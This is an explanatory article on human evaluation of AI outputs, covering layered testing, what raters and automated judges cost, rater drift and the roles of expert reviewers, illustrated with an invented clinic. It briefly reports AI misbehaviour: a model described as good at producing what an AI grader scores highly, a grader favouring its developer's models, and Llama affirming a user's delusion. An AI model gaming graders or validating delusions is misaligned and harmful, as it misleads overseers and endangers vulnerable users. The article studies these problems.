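# Human evaluation as the top layer of AI quality assurance: cost, rater agreement and expert review

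## What human evaluation is and why it sits at the top of the tests

Human evaluation of an AI system means that people, called raters, rate or review its outputs to measure their quality. A rater gives an output a label such as pass or fail, a score, or a preference over another output. Raters can be members of the public or employees of the company that built the system. When they are professionally qualified in the subject of the output, their work is called expert review. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), the AI models that produce text, seldom rely on raters alone. They run software checks and AI graders first. Human evaluation is the top layer above these tests, and it covers a small share of the outputs, usually shortly before a release.

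An invented clinic has an AI assistant that drafts 10,000 replies a month to patients' messages. A nurse or doctor opens each draft, edits it or leaves it as it is, and sends it. Real healthcare providers already use such tools at a comparable scale. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that Oded Nov's team observed more than 55,000 patient messages in ten months, or about 5,500 a month, on a portal that drafted replies automatically. The drafts can go wrong in different ways, and no one kind of test catches them all. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) mentions errors and superfluous detail, both of which give physicians more editing to do. At the invented clinic, a draft might also give the wrong appointment time or miss that a patient's sore calf could be a sign of a blood clot.

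### The layers of testing

The cheapest test is a code check, which ordinary software can perform. At the clinic, a code check can verify that a draft stays under a length limit, contains no other patient's record number, and gives the same appointment time as the booking system. The result is either yes or no, and it is the same every time the check is run on the same draft and booking data.

Software of that kind can't check whether a draft answers what the patient asked. For such questions, teams use an automated judge, an AI model instructed to grade outputs, often called an LLM judge. Its instructions usually include a rubric, the written criteria for grading. *Design your evaluations*, from Google's Chrome for Developers course, uses both methods on a sample application that writes a motto and picks a colour palette for a company. Code checks the data format, the length of the motto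 and the contrast between text and background, and an automated judge assesses whether the motto suits the brand and whether it is toxic.

Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing* arranges these graders in four layers, with human testing as the acceptance test. A companion lesson, Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations*, supplies the schedule:

| Layer | What grades the outputs | Inputs | When it runs |
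|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Code checks | 10 to 30, fixed and handmade | Every code merge |
| Extended unit tests | Automated judge | About 30, fixed | Every code merge |
| Regression tests | Code checks and automated judge | About 1,000, fixed; another 1,000 fresh ones for each release candidate | Before major deployments |
| Human acceptance test | People, including a subject expert | A small random sample of the release candidate's outputs | Final sign-off before a release |

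The automatic checks run whenever a programmer's change is merged into the shared code, which may happen many times a day. The regression inputs stay fixed so that a drop in the score indicates a problem with the system rather than harder questions. But a team that adjusts its instructions daily against the same inputs ends up fitting them to those inputs, so the release candidate has to be tested on new ones. In the acceptance test, people can object to problems that no written criterion covers, and they also audit the automated judge.

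After release, teams can use monitoring and A/B tests to see how the system does with real users. Monitoring means running checks on live traffic and watching for complaints and odd patterns. An A/B test splits users between two versions and compares the results. The clinic, for example, could count how many patients in each group write back within two days with the same question. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, lists the limits of both methods. Monitoring catches a problem only after it has reached users, and live traffic has no correct answers to grade against. An A/B test needs days or weeks and plenty of traffic, and it gives little information about why one version did better.

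### Two meanings of "top"

Chrome for Developers gives two reasons for putting human evaluation at the top of the tests. People are slower and more expensive than machine graders, so they come last. Human judgment is also the standard that the automated judge has to match. When the human check fails, either the judge has drifted or the human standard has moved, and the judge needs to be recalibrated.

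Cost determines how often a team can afford to run a test, but it has no bearing on which test is right when two of them conflict. If human review became free, the clinic would run it on every draft, and a clinician's opinion of a draft would carry the same weight it carries now. Similarly, raising the price of an automated judge to a thousand dollars a verdict wouldn't make it the standard.

In practice, too, the most expensive test is not always the most authoritative. In *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, the consultant Hamel Husain (2024) ranks tests in three levels by cost. The most expensive is the A/B test, which runs only after significant product changes, while human and model grading share the middle level. Yet when Husain tuned an automated judge, he used a mid-level test as the standard: the judgments of a colleague who filled in a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 examples every few days.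 Anthropic's developer documentation ranks code-based grading, one of the cheapest methods, as the fastest and most reliable, and advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand.

A reference label is the verdict on an output against which a team checks other raters or an automated judge. Using the human verdict as that label needs a justification other than cost. This is easy to give for criteria such as whether a reply is clear and kind, because these depend on how people take the reply and there is no further standard to check their reactions against. Anthropic accordingly reserves systematic human studies for calibrating automated judges and for grading subjective outputs where human consensus is the reference standard.

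Another argument for human evaluation concerns chains of models, in which one model grades another and a third grades the grading. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, warns that such a chain can become consistent with itself while departing from human judgment, because a preference the models share, such as for fluent over accurate text, gets stronger at each step. It recommends checking the chain against criteria that are either human or "task-grounded". The check therefore has to come from outside the models, but a person is only one option, and the clinic's appointment times are better checked against the booking system.

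People's ratings also change over time, which makes them an imperfect standard. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, mixed in with other ideas. The two sets of overall scores agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their earlier score. A person's score had to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before one could be confident that they had really changed their mind.

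Those shifts went in both directions, but on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, voters became harsher over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It also rose within the same voters, so newcomers with higher demands can't be the whole explanation. Voters' choices between the models held steady in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes. These were members of the public voting on general chat, and trained clinicians might be steadier. Still, if the clinic's raters pass 90% of drafts in January and 85% in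 December, the assistant may be no worse. To find out, the clinic would have to include some of January's drafts, unchanged, among those rated in December.

### Where an exact check settles the matter

For some outputs, a human check of correctness adds very little. Proof-checking software such as Lean tests every step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic, so a proof it accepts is correct. A mathematician should still make sure that the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind, and may learn from the proof why the theorem is true, but doesn't need to recheck the steps. Software can also check arithmetic. If a draft tells a parent to give a child of 18 kilograms 15 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram, software can confirm that the dose is 270 milligrams, and paying a doctor to redo the multiplication wastes money. A doctor is needed to judge whether 15 milligrams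 per kilogram is right for this child.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build tests for an LLM's outputs. Five of the practitioners distrusted their own grades on criteria that a program could evaluate better, such as word count.

An exact check can still apply the wrong criterion, and a person has to notice when it does. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. A researcher then found several faults in the grading, including that it rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After the team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, it scored 95%. Shankar and colleagues observed a subtler problem. Two participants in their study wanted no hashtags in the output, and both got the same code check, which looked for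 the hash character. One was content for "Nike" to appear without its hash, so the check worked. The other wanted Nike left out altogether, and grading more outputs could not make the check match that preference.

### What human evaluation is not

The clinic has almost no human evaluation, even though its staff already look at all 10,000 drafts before sending them. A nurse who approves a draft is trying to get a message to a patient, and any information the click provides about the draft's quality is a by-product.

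A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* showed how poor human evaluation can be when it is a by-product of ordinary work. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before "sending". The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, while 75% of them considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply with an error in it, according to Medical Economics. The sample was small and came from one hospital system, and physicians may pay less attention to a simulated inbox than to real patients. But a clinic that counted every unedited draft as a pass would pass some dangerous ones.

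Edits mislead in the other direction. In the live trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians nearly always needed to edit AI drafts before sending them. An edit can correct a dose or just change a greeting, and nobody can tell which without reading the log of edits. For human evaluation at the clinic, a clinician who isn't working through an inbox would set aside separate time to answer a set question about each draft in a sample.

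Collecting preferences to train a model also differs from evaluation, even when the rater's task is identical. When a rater picks the better of two replies, the team can use that choice to measure the system or to train the model to produce more replies of the preferred kind. Chen and colleagues point out that human preferences are used both to rank models on public leaderboards and to train them. Using the same judgments for both is a problem because a model tuned to a set of judgments will look good when measured against them. Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this when they tuned an idea-selecting system to their researchers' first round of ratings. Its choices agreed better with that round, but the apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for how the researchers' own ratings had changed by the second round.

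### The objection: people should come first

Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar think human review belongs at the start of testing rather than the end, because the layered picture assumes that the team knows what to test, and it usually doesn't. *AI Evals*, a hamel.dev guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, begins with error analysis, in which a person reads outputs before there is a rubric or a judge.

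1. Gather about 100 varied traces. A trace is the full record of one interaction, here the patient's message, whatever the assistant looked up, and the draft. An AI agent can help to pick a varied set.
2. A clinician reads the first 30 by hand and writes free notes on anything that looks wrong from the patient's side. It is enough to note the first failure in each trace, since later ones often follow from it. The clinician leaves causes alone for now, and also records problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing booking link.
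3. Group the notes into types of failure and count them. A model may propose the groups, but a person has to revise them, because a model can lump together failures that need different repairs.
4. Let the agent search the remaining traces for likely cases of the failures in the notes. The clinician accepts or rejects each suggestion.
5. Stop when new traces no longer reveal new types of failure or change the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation. A hundred traces is the rough minimum, and reading continues past it for as long as it teaches anything.

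The team decides what to automate only after that. It fixes obvious faults directly, writes code checks where a rule is enough, and builds automated judges for persistent failures that require judgment. hamel.dev advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading, because reviewers focused on ticking items overlook whatever the rubric leaves out.

That advice is based on the study of nine practitioners. Shankar and colleagues gave them a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets, and a tool for turning their grades and criteria into automatic tests. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had begun by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most of the items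 to be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers called the pattern criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. Unlike voters on Chatbot Arena, who became harder to satisfy, these participants were discovering what they wanted to ask for, and sometimes they ended up asking for less.

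The experiment can't show whether the criteria would settle if people read for longer, because sessions allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool and the participants had answered a public call for people interested in this problem. Shankar and colleagues argue that the criteria would keep changing, because they depend on the outputs, which change whenever the model or its instructions do.

Anthropic and hamel.dev disagree less than they seem to about whether to write tests first. Anthropic recommends building tests for planned abilities before the system has them, while hamel.dev answers the question with "Generally no". But Anthropic also suggests starting from 20 to 50 tasks that come from real failures, and its engineers don't trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints where success is clear in advance. The two sources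 differ on how much of "good" a team can state before seeing any outputs. The clinic can write "never reveal another patient's details" on the first day, but it will have a much harder time with "reassure the patient without brushing off the symptom" until a clinician has read a few dozen attempts.

So the objection is right about the order. The Chrome course partly supports it by recommending case-by-case rubrics that include real mistakes testers and users have seen, which someone must have found by reading outputs. But the acceptance test stays at the top of the stack, so people work at both ends.

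Error analysis also has weaknesses. The figures of 30 and 100 are rules of thumb from practice, not experimental results. If the clinic read 100 drafts at random, it would have a 37% chance of missing a failure that affects one draft in a hundred, which at this volume means 100 patients a month. The agent's search improves the odds of finding failures that resemble those already in the notes but does little for the rest. The hamel.dev guide keeps the agent out of the first 30 traces because its guesses can bias the reader. From the 31st onward, however, the clinician is accepting or rejecting a machine's proposals, much as the physicians in the simulation were. Including a few random traces in every batch and repeating the analysis provide some protection. The guide recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 a week in between.

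## What human review costs compared with an automated judge

A clinician can read 10 or 20 of the assistant's traces in about an hour a week. Grading a thousand drafts before a release takes far longer, so the clinic will want to know what an automated judge would cost instead. In published estimates, human review costs from 35 to several hundred times as much as an automated judge. Most of these estimates compare only wages and model fees, and for a small team the omitted costs can determine which option it chooses.

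### What goes into a human review

The labour cost of a human review is the reading time multiplied by the hourly pay and the number of raters who see each output. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) has a cheap example, in which raters decide whether a model's explanation of a persuasive image is grounded. Three raters spend a minute each at $12 an hour, the rate that the research platform Prolific recommends, so each explanation costs $0.60. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes two seconds and costs $0.017, about a thirty-fifth as much. The one-minute reading time is an assumption, and the $0.60 excludes recruitment and training.

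Experts charge more per hour and usually have more to read. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the labour in one expert review of a research proposal at $54.90, against $0.0046 for an AI model to compare two proposals, so an expert review costs about 12,000 times as much as a comparison. But the model has to compare every proposal with every other one. Thirty proposals need 30 expert reviews or 435 comparisons, which makes the experts 823 times as expensive. With 70 proposals the ratio falls to 346, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of proposals. A cost comparison therefore has to include the number of judgments as well as the price of each.

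Training adds to the cost of each hour of rating. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a worker in the UK who evaluated AI responses for $15 an hour. Over three months, he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. An employer that paid for both would spend $720 on 36 hours of ratings, or $20 an hour. The added cost per hour would be higher on a shorter project, because raters need the same training however few outputs they grade.

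### The bill for GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures on what expert review requires. It tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and industrial engineering. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI released 220, five for each occupation. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A professional would need almost seven hours, on average, to complete one of the released tasks.

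The paper's estimate of review costs covers only the time spent grading, so it excludes recruitment. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten contributed to the full set of tasks. OpenAI then found additional experts to do the grading.

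Graders worked in the relevant occupation. They read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. For each task, OpenAI took three outputs from each model and had three people grade each output, giving nine comparisons per model.

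Graders took over an hour on average to make a comparison. OpenAI's monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes when a grader saw a particular question for the first time. That first review cost $86 at the median US wage for each occupation.

OpenAI doesn't give a total cost for grading a model, but its averages allow an estimate. Three outputs and three graders for each of 220 tasks make 1,980 comparisons, and $86 for 109 minutes is about $47 an hour. Grading one model would therefore cost roughly $94,000 if every comparison takes an hour, or about $170,000 if every comparison takes 109 minutes. Ranking several models' outputs in one sitting would lower the cost, since the grader has to absorb the request and the files only once. Paying market rates would raise it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that median wages probably understate the cost of people chosen for their experience.

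Human grading is also slow. Each occupation has five open tasks, which require 45 comparisons per model. Three graders sharing them would do 15 each, or about 27 hours of work at 109 minutes per comparison. Even if all 132 graders started on the same morning, the results would take more than three working days. A team that changes its system daily can't wait that long for every version.

OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 and compared its verdicts with the experts' on whether the model's work or the human's was better. Two verdicts counted as full agreement if they matched, half if only one was a tie, and none if they favoured opposite sides. Agreement was 71% between two experts and 66% between the grader and an expert.

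OpenAI kept expert comparison as its recommended method and said it did not consider the grader a full substitute, even though the gap in agreement was only five points and the grader would avoid a six-figure bill. One reason is that the grader could not handle every task. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, including software tasks in languages other than Python and tasks that needed the internet, and left them out of the agreement figures.

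The other, more damaging reason is that the grader agreed less well with experts when it assessed the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own outputs. An error that depends on who made the model is unacceptable in a benchmark that ranks OpenAI's models against those of its competitors. Agreement was also highest for the weaker models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so the grader was least dependable on the strongest models, where the comparison with professionals was most in doubt. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and a newer model may well grade better, but a team would still have to check for this bias before using a model to grade others from the same developer.

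*GDPval* also shows how much of the saving from AI disappears once someone has to check the work. GPT-5 alone was 474 times cheaper than a professional. When Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert reviews the model's output and redoes the task whenever it is worse than a professional's, the saving shrank to a factor of 1.18. With the older GPT-4o, whose work experts preferred only 12.5% of the time, checking and redoing cost more than doing the job unaided.

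### What expert raters are paid

Teams that hire professionals by the hour often have to offer more than the median wage. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects offers from the public job boards of companies that supply raters to AI developers. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median offer for medicine and nursing ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI. The range was $20 to $141 for law and $30 to $110 for software. Some of this spread comes from hiring in different countries, but offers also vary widely among jobs open to US residents. For those jobs, the median offer in the combined category of law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

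These figures are advertised rates, and a job board can't show how many hours anyone worked at them. The jobs include producing training material as well as rating outputs. A client that hires through such a company also pays the company's margin on top of the worker's rate.

News reports describe a similar market. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting of offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour or more, but describes the work as precarious even for elite professionals. The best available figure for average pay comes from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training. Angelo's Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*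 (2026) reported that Mercor's website claimed an average of $86 an hour, while its listings ran from $10 to $150. This self-reported average covers every field Mercor recruits in. At $86 an hour, the higher estimate for grading one model on GDPval would rise from $170,000 to about $309,000.

The clinic's replies are much shorter than a GDPval task. A clinician who spends three minutes rating a reply at $100 an hour costs $5. At the lowest and highest advertised rates for medicine and nursing, those three minutes would cost $1.85 and $9. Having two clinicians rate each reply would double these costs.

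### What an automated judge costs

The most visible cost of an automated judge is the fee for each call, which depends on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model reads and writes. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) calculates the fee for judging one turn of a conversation with a business assistant that looks up documents. Reading 3,000 tokens at $3 per million costs $0.009, and writing 400 tokens at $12 per million costs just under $0.005. That comes to about $0.014 a turn, or $6.60 for a test set of 469 turns.

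The choice of model can change this fee greatly. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a thousand judgments cost $12.18 with GPT-6 Astra, $0.39 with GPT-4.1 mini and $0.044 with JEV, the judge that the paper proposes. On 4,850 judgments from public benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge, for half the fee. JEV came within 1.7 points of GPT-6 Astra for less than a two-hundredth of the fee. A clinic should therefore try some cheap models before assuming that it needs an expensive one.

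One call per output may be too few, because a judge can return different verdicts on the same output. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, note that teams commonly query a judge several times and average the scores. They propose making more of the repeat calls on outputs whose scores vary most. In their experiments, this needed almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives for the same worst-case error. The cost of repeat calls adds up when someone is testing the judges themselves. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports spending about $5,000 to run four judges ten times each over the outputs of ten models. Repeating the pairwise comparisons with the answers in the opposite order, to check for position effects, would have roughly doubled their cost.

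An automated judge can cost more than the work it judges. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used AI to convert 1,802 database files from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The conversion cost about $1.20, and the judge cost about two and a half times as much, or $3. A team that had set aside a small percentage of its model fees for evaluation would have needed many times its budget, but only a couple of dollars more. Paying an engineer to spend one minute on each file would have cost about $900 at $30 an hour, the lowest median offer for software work on the AITraining.jobs list.

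The fee also understates the full cost of a trustworthy result. In a separate study of database migration, Grynets and colleagues found that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with the model's randomness set to zero. They estimate that adding repeats and control runs makes an evaluation two to three times as expensive.

An automated judge also needs people to write its instructions, connect it to the clinic's system, and compare its verdicts with human labels. The clinic needs more labels if it wants to know the judge's error rates more precisely. Each criterion also needs its own comparison, because a judge that assesses clarity well may still be useless for assessing reassurance. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication that compared experts and AI judges on 21 aspects of a conversation. Agreement ranged from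 0.17 to 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison also has to be repeated. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, warns that providers often update their models, sometimes without an explicit version change, so a judge's behavior can change even if the clinic hasn't altered it. Commey recommends that every application keep a sample of human-reviewed outputs for calibration. Maintaining a judge therefore includes paying for human review, and that expense rises with clinicians' pay. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey roughly estimates that a thousand human evaluations cost $1,000 or more and take several days, while a judge costs $10 to $50 and takes a few hours.

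### When the judge repays its cost

The clinic can combine these costs in a break-even calculation. The prices here are invented, but the costs per review and per call are in line with published ones. A human review costs $5. The judge costs $0.02 per reply. Setting it up costs $3,000, which covers 200 labelled replies at $5 each and 20 hours of engineering at $100 an hour. Rechecking it costs $250 a month, which covers 30 new labels and an hour of engineering.

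| Replies reviewed per month | Human review | Judge, including rechecks | Monthly saving | Time to repay $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $250 | $251 | –$1 | Never |
| 100 | $500 | $252 | $248 | 12 months |
| 200 | $1,000 | $254 | $746 | 4 months |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $270 | $4,730 | 19 days |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $450 | $49,550 | 2 days |

The price per call hardly matters at low volumes. Even if the judge were free to run, it would only break even at 50 replies a month, because the rechecks alone cost as much as having people review all 50. The setup cost can also recur. If the provider withdraws the judge's model after a year and the clinic has to repeat the setup, a judge that grades 100 replies a month will have saved no money overall.

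The saving in the last row is real only if the clinic would otherwise have bought the human reviews, and no clinic of this size would spend $50,000 a month on grading every draft. If it would have paid for 200 reviews but has a judge grade all 10,000 drafts instead, it pays $450 rather than $1,000 and gets much wider coverage from a less proven grader. Whether this is better for the clinic depends on which errors the judge misses.

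The calculation so far assumes that people and the judge find the same errors. Suppose instead that 2% of replies contain a serious error, and that clinicians catch 90% of these errors while the judge catches 70%. Two hundred replies a month would then contain four serious errors, and the judge would miss 0.8 more of them than the clinicians. If a missed error costs the clinic $500 on average, in complaints, repeat appointments and delayed treatment, the monthly saving falls from $746 to $346 and the judge takes almost nine months to repay its cost. At $1,000 per missed error, the extra misses cost $800 a month, which exceeds the $746 saving, so the judge never repays its cost. Above about $1,245 per missed error, the judge loses money at any volume, because the expected cost of the extra misses per reply is greater than the saving per reply.

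The adjustment can also favour the judge. In the simulated inbox described earlier, physicians sent at least a third of the faulty drafts unedited. If the clinic's reviewers catch only 60% of serious errors and the judge still catches 70%, replacing them saves another $400 a month at $1,000 per error, and the judge pays for itself in under three months. It would still save money at 50 replies a month, but recovering the setup cost would take two and a half years. A clinic that assumes its clinicians catch nearly everything can choose the wrong option, so it should plant known errors among the replies and count how many the clinicians find.

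False alarms cost money too. In the study of persuasive images, the judge and the human majority disagreed on 42 explanations, and in 33 of those cases the judge had rejected an explanation that people accepted. People also accepted 96% of what the judge accepted, so few bad explanations got through. But if the clinic's judge flags 20 good replies a month and a clinician rereads each one, the saving falls by $100.

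The cost of a missed error is the hardest figure to estimate, since a few cases can account for most of the damage. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked additional experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work. The experts called about 3% of these failures catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and suggestions that would cause physical harm. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". An agreement rate gives both kinds of failure the same weight, and the researchers acknowledge that their cost analysis doesn't capture catastrophic mistakes. An average cost per error is therefore a poor basis for a clinic's decisions about human review.

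### What to send to people

Commey's advice is to automate as many checks as possible and reserve human review for questions that are truly subjective. That leaves out stakes. Whether a sore calf needs urgent attention is a medical question with better and worse answers, yet it is the last one the clinic should leave to a judge alone. A rule that takes account of stakes, volume and whether anyone can write the criterion down would go through these steps for each criterion, in order:

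1. If a program can decide it exactly, use a code check at any volume.
2. If a single missed error could seriously harm someone, have a qualified person review every output to which the criterion applies. A judge can add a second opinion, but its approval doesn't replace the review.
3. If nobody can yet write the criterion clearly enough for a colleague to apply it, have people review a sample until someone can. A judge has nothing reliable to work from before then.
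4. For everything else, compare the monthly volume with the break-even point. Below it, use people. Above it, use a judge that has passed a test on that criterion, and have people review the outputs it flags or is unsure about, plus a random sample of those it passes.

The random sample in the last step is necessary because a judge can be confident and wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* proposes in its subtitle to "accept when confident, escalate when unsure", which saves human time on easy cases. But if people reviewed only the escalated cases, they would never find the judge's confident errors.

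At the clinic, code still checks appointment times. Replies to patients who report chest pain, a swollen calf or thoughts of suicide go to a clinician for a separate review outside the inbox. If there are 150 of these a month, the reviews cost $750. Clinicians also assess whether replies are reassuring, until they can explain what they are looking for. The criteria for whether a reply answers the patient's question are easier to write down, and the clinic wants to check this on a thousand drafts before each release, so an automated judge can do most of the checking.

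## Choosing the raters and deciding what experts are for

At the prices used so far, an hour of a clinician's time costs the clinic $100. An hour from a crowd worker, a member of the public who does small paid tasks online, costs $12. The crowd worker's answers to some questions about a draft are just as good as the clinician's, but answers to others are close to worthless, usually because the rater needs to know something that isn't on the screen.

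| Raters | At the clinic | Can judge | Can't judge reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowd workers | Adults hired through a platform such as Prolific | Whether a reply is readable, polite and on topic | Medical accuracy, or small errors in fluent text |
| Trained non-experts | Receptionists who have practised with the rubric | Whether a reply meets a clearly written criterion | Whether the criterion is right, or what to do when it doesn't fit |
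| Domain experts | Nurses and doctors | Whether the advice is safe and complete | How a worried patient will take the wording |
| The system's own users | Patients who receive the replies | Whether the reply answered what they meant to ask | Errors they lack the knowledge to notice |

### Crowd workers and fluent text

Translation researchers discovered early how much the choice of raters can change a result. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Markus Freitag and colleagues (2021) hired professional translators to re-evaluate the top English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from a 2020 machine translation competition. The translators saw the whole document and marked each error by type and severity. Their ranking differed substantially from that of the competition's crowd workers and put human translations clearly ahead of machine output. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals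 better than the crowd workers did. The professionals also had a more demanding task, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues (2021) tested untrained people on the simpler question of whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. Participants were right about 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and about 50%, the same as guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3. The researchers then tried three quick forms of training: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. The best raised accuracy to only 55%, and the improvement didn't hold across all three kinds of text.

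Participants often gave contradictory reasons for their guesses about who wrote a recipe, which suggests they had no dependable way of reading the texts. Quality scores from the same people would deserve little trust, although judging whether a recipe works is a different task from guessing who wrote it.

Later work found that experience can make a large difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked five people who used chatbots heavily for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Their advantage came from long exposure to AI-generated text, which a short set of instructions can't replace.

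### What non-experts and users notice

Many faults in a specialised product are unrelated to the specialism. Husain describes on hamel.dev how he found several as an outsider. Text-message chatbots lost track when people split a thought over several short messages, and other chatbots failed to ask a follow-up question when a request was obviously vague. A receptionist at the clinic could notice that a draft answers only the first of a patient's three messages. The guide recommends leaving judgments that need specialised knowledge to an expert and starting on the rest without waiting for one.

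Reviewers may also need expertise in a language. If some of the clinic's patients write in Spanish, an English-speaking doctor could read machine translations of the drafts, but translation can lose the tone, and what counts as a respectful tone varies between cultures. hamel.dev recommends having a reviewer who knows both the language and the users' culture set the standard.

Unlike other raters, users know what they wanted. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that user feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative. Mowshowitz concludes that the model can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user is asking for, and that it is good at producing what an AI grader will score highly. Volunteered feedback can't establish how often the model misunderstands requests, but a test made of hard, clearly stated problems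 would be unlikely to reveal the fault at all.

User satisfaction is a poor guide to quality when users can't see the fault. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to people with psychosis. In one test message, the user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack from forces that looked like green shadows. Meta's model Llama affirmed the powers and suggested creating a protective barrier. A person who held that delusion might well have given the reply the top rating. Similarly, a warm message recommending gentle stretches will please the clinic's patient with the sore calf if they have never heard of a blood clot in the leg.

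### The four jobs of an expert

Experts can do four jobs in human evaluation: write the criteria, produce the reference labels, settle disputes between other raters (adjudication), and sign off a release. Teams often hire an expert to "do the evaluation" without separating these jobs, although the jobs take very different amounts of time and only some need an expert throughout.

Writing criteria can be quick. hamel.dev suggests borrowing a method from usability testing, in which the expert thinks aloud while reviewing a handful of outputs, and reports that a single hour can uncover a lot. The clinic would have to repeat the session as its criteria change. Labelling takes much longer, since 200 replies at three minutes each come to ten hours. If two trained non-experts do the labelling and disagree about 10% of the replies, a doctor can settle those 20 cases in an hour. Signing off may take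 only an afternoon, but whoever does it must have the authority to stop the release.

The psychosis study separated writing the criteria from labelling the replies. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists advised on seven yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's reply, such as whether it validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two raters without clinical training practised applying the questions to replies to three messages, and the team refined the definitions on which they agreed poorly. The raters then labelled 64 replies, which came from four models responding to 16 other messages adapted from published case descriptions.

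Each rater made 448 judgments. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences together, and Reese and colleagues used the resulting labels as the reference for testing three automated judges. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.75 against those labels.

The division of labour was possible because the clinicians had turned a question that takes clinical knowledge, whether a reply is safe for someone with psychosis, into several that can be answered by careful reading. A rater can check whether a reply contains "any actionable advice or suggestions" without clinical knowledge, because the clinicians have already ruled that a chatbot's advice, beyond a referral, is a risk. The clinicians' criteria also prevent mistakes a layperson would be likely to make. Under one criterion, challenging the delusion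 is a fault, though an untrained rater might have rewarded it as honesty.

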